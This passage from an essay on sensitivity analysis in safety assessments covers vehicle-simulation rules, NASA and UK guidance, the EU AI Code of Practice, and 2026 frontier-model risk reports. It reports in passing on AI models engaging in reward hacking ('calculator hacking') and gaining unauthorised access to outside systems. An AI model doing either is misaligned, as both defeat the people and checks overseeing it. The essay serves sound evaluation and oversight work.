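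The rules on reproduction are good too. Manufacturers must be able to rerun a random simulation exactly, store every version of the simulation that produced data for certification, and trace each output to its set-up. They put the evidence in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which may audit it or run physical tests. The authority may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its modelling team's expertise. Part 4 does not require the manufacturer to publish the handbook.

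Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must show every year that their safety performance is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. Sensitivity analysis cannot replace this check, though serious accidents may be too rare to reveal a wrong assumption quickly.

Part 4 has not changed since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited sales of cars with automated valet parking. The earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The new regulation amends only Parts 1 and 2 of Annex III and adds an annex on parking.

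### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation would be blocked if more than a fifth of the participating countries did so.

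These rules rely more on a "safety case", the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the forum's minutes, which the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs reproduces in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a safety case as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. The stated assumptions therefore matter more, because the assessor is judging an argument.

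Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the paragraphs of Regulation 185 on choosing scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but it quotes much of the wording directly. Manufacturers must describe how they selected scenarios and use appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space. They must also state the methods, metrics and targets they used to judge that their tests reasonably cover the conditions the vehicle is designed for. Assessors then consider simulation, track and road tests together.

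Coverage does not show how a result depends on the scenario parameters. Policy B exceeded the 5% limit in 6 of the 24 combinations used to illustrate scenario discovery. An evaluator who ran all 24 could report complete coverage of that grid without saying which combinations failed, or that *p* was 0.03 or above in every failure. A sensitivity analysis would need no further runs, but the paragraphs on coverage do not require one.

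Rules on simulators may come to require sensitivity analysis. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. If these resemble the EU's, they will include a sensitivity analysis of the simulator. United Nations Regulation 171, on driver assistance, is a precedent for such a resemblance, as it has an annex with almost the same title as the EU's Part 4. An amendment of 10 June to the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. That would help with structural assumptions, although naming a limitation does not show how much it affects the result.

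Much will depend on the official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a draft that covers frameworks for simulation credibility. In April, the European Commission proposed text for the paragraph on scenario selection that encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. A manufacturer would then be encouraged to explain why it ran, say, 10,000 scenarios, but the assessor would have no common standard for deciding whether that is enough.

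### Standards from outside the car industry

NASA introduced its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The standard grades a result's credibility from 0 to 4 on several factors, one of which, "results robustness", covers sensitivity analysis. In the 2008 edition, a result scores 1 if the analysts have only qualitative estimates of its sensitivities, 2 if they know them for a few parameters, 3 for many, and 4 for most, with the key ones identified. Duffey's remark that modest increases in the frequency or severity of the adverse regime can greatly affect tail risk would probably score 1, and the specimen would score 2.

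A grade is easier to read than a table of indices, and it lets an engineer report a result while admitting that the analysis is weak. But the grade measures how much the analysts know about the sensitivities, not how large they are, so a simulation could score 4 and still give a failure rate anywhere between 0 and 50%, depending on the scenario parameters.

The Aqua Book is the British government's guidance on analysis for ministers and officials. The Treasury published it in 2015, following a review of government models after errors in the award of a railway franchise. It says analysts should explore uncertainty in proportion to the stakes, including by sensitivity analysis, and explain that uncertainty to whoever commissioned the work. The 2003 edition of the Green Book, its older companion on public spending, is more specific. It calls switching values a crucial input to the decision and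 says they should be prominent in any appraisal.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary and covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms, but may do so in words instead of numbers. Its closest requirement to sensitivity analysis concerns the report that companies submit to the EU's AI Office for each model. In it, they must justify why the risk is acceptable, explain the safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

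Those conditions are switching values expressed in words. "The justification fails if attackers gain access to the model's weights" or "if more than 1% of users can bypass the safeguards" would be an informative answer, but "if capabilities increase significantly" would give the reader almost no information. The clause's usefulness therefore depends on the AI Office's willingness to send back vague answers.

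| Rules | Closest requirement to sensitivity analysis | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Duffey | Sensitivity of results to key scenario parameters | Not specified |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Sensitivity of simulation output to the simulator's parameters | Approval authority |
| UN rules on automated driving | Exploration and coverage of the scenario space | Assessors of the safety case |
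| NASA standard | A grade for how well analysts know the sensitivities | The decision-maker |
| Aqua Book | Proportionate analysis of uncertainty | Whoever commissioned the work |
| Code of Practice | Conditions under which the justification fails | EU AI Office |

### Whether an outsider could find the main assumption

Several 2026 reports on frontier models give enough detail for an outsider to find at least one decisive assumption, but none has a table like the specimen.

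In OpenAI's study of forecasts made before release, Williams and colleagues reported the predicted rates beside the rates after release and traced the large error for calculator hacking mainly to the simulated environment. Readers can therefore tell that a better simulator would improve that forecast more than a larger sample would. But the comparison was possible only after release, and the people deciding whether to release the model needed the information earlier.

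Anthropic's assessment of its models' unauthorised access to outside systems reports two searches. The first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one in 47,000. The second found four in about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, or one in 120 million. Because Anthropic published both, readers can see that the rate depends far more on the choice of transcripts than on whether the search found three incidents or four. A company that wanted to look safe could have accurately reported only the second rate.

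METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic depends on two judgements: how much progress has accelerated, and how much of the acceleration AI caused. On a logarithmic scale, the speed-up due to AI is the overall speed-up raised to the power of that share:

| Judgement varied | Range | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 times, 80% | 1.7 |
| Overall acceleration | 1.3 to 3 times | 1.2 to 2.4 |
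| Share caused by AI | 60% to 100% | 1.5 to 2.0 |

The range for the share is invented, but it would have to be much wider for the share to matter as much as the overall acceleration. An outsider can work this out because METR stated both numbers.

However, outsiders cannot check where the numbers came from. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR, which had seen internal data, concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Readers with only the published report would have struggled to discover the problem, and a sensitivity table there would not have helped much if its ranges had been built around the same low figure.

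### Ranges chosen to flatter

An evaluator who wants a reassuring result can choose ranges that produce one. With *p* at 0.02, four ranges for the cost of an adverse step, all containing the baseline of 2.0, lead to different impressions of policy B:

| Range for the cost | B's failure rate | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 2.15 | 2.0% throughout | The cost has no effect |
| 1.90 to 2.10 | 0% to 2.0% | The headline is the worst case |
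| 1.80 to 2.20 | 0% to 4.0% | B always meets the 5% limit |
| 1.60 to 2.40 | 0% to 5.9% | B may exceed the limit |

The numbers in every row are correct. In a 1985 article on sensitivity analysis in econometrics, the economist Edward Leamer wrote that he would accept a conclusion as sturdy only if the range of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions was narrow enough to be useful. The first two rows fail this test, because their range of conclusions is only narrow enough to be useful when their range of assumptions is too narrow to be credible.

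One remedy is to fix the ranges and publish them with a date before running the simulation, so that the evaluator cannot adjust them after seeing the results. But early runs often show that a range was unreasonable, for instance because it includes speeds that no vehicle can reach. An evaluator should be free to correct such a mistake, provided the report gives results for both the original and the corrected range. Fixing ranges in advance also does not stop an evaluator from choosing ranges they already know from earlier projects to be harmless.

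A better protection is to have someone else choose the ranges, ideally someone who loses nothing if the system fails its test. Reviewers can be too trusting, but this can be tested, as SaferAI showed by inserting false probabilities into a model. Switching values also help because they do not depend on the ranges. B breaks the limit at a cost of about 2.33 whichever row of the table an evaluator prints, so a reader who considers 2.4 plausible can see that the verdict may not hold.

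In 2013, Andrea Saltelli, whose review found so many inadequate sensitivity analyses, and several colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. Its seven rules cover the whole process by which a model supports a decision. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether the modellers used mathematics to impress more than to inform, and whether they understated or exaggerated the uncertainty. A company that opposes a safety rule, for example, may exaggerate uncertainty by choosing enormous parameter ranges so that nothing about the danger seems established.

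Another rule is to do the right sums, which means analyzing the output that matters to the decision. The estimates for a 14-day waiting period differed greatly between milestones, so someone could correctly vary every parameter behind the delay to one milestone and still mislead a government that cares about another. An ordinary sensitivity analysis cannot detect this problem because it doesn't test the choice of output.

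Sensitivity auditing does not produce a score, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model was built to answer the right question. It suits a public dispute about a measure better than the routine approval of a braking system, where the rules already specify most of the question.

### Unread tables and secret details

The specimen table has 14 rows for a world with two uncertain parameters. A real simulation could have dozens of such parameters, and the EU's simulation handbook also has to cover software versions, staff training and numerical errors. A busy official will probably read the headline estimate and skip the rest.

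The evaluator can put the most important part of the analysis in the headline: "B fails in about 2% of runs, but plausible assumptions give anything from 0 to 8%, depending mainly on how costly an adverse step is." This takes a few seconds to read and is hard to quote without the range. The full table is still worth publishing even if few people read it, since one of them may work for a competitor or a regulator and have good reason to look for mistakes. Publishing it as a data file with one row per setting would let those readers redo the ranking with their own ranges.

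Secrecy is harder to deal with. Some scenario details would help attackers, such as the prompts that most reliably make a model misbehave, and others are commercially valuable, such as a car maker's fleet data. But evaluators can often withhold these details and still report the sensitivities. For example, they can report that the failure rate doubles if users try five times instead of once, without revealing what the users typed. They can also express a switching value as a percentage, so that readers learn that a 17% higher cost would reverse the verdict without learning the cost itself.

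When evidence has to stay secret, an outside reviewer can see all of it and publish a judgement, as METR did with Anthropic. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so it should know who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer asked for and did not get, and whether the company could change the text. A redacted report should at least list the parameters it leaves out and indicate whether any of them could reverse the conclusion. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether an omission is harmless or hides an assumption on which the whole estimate depends.
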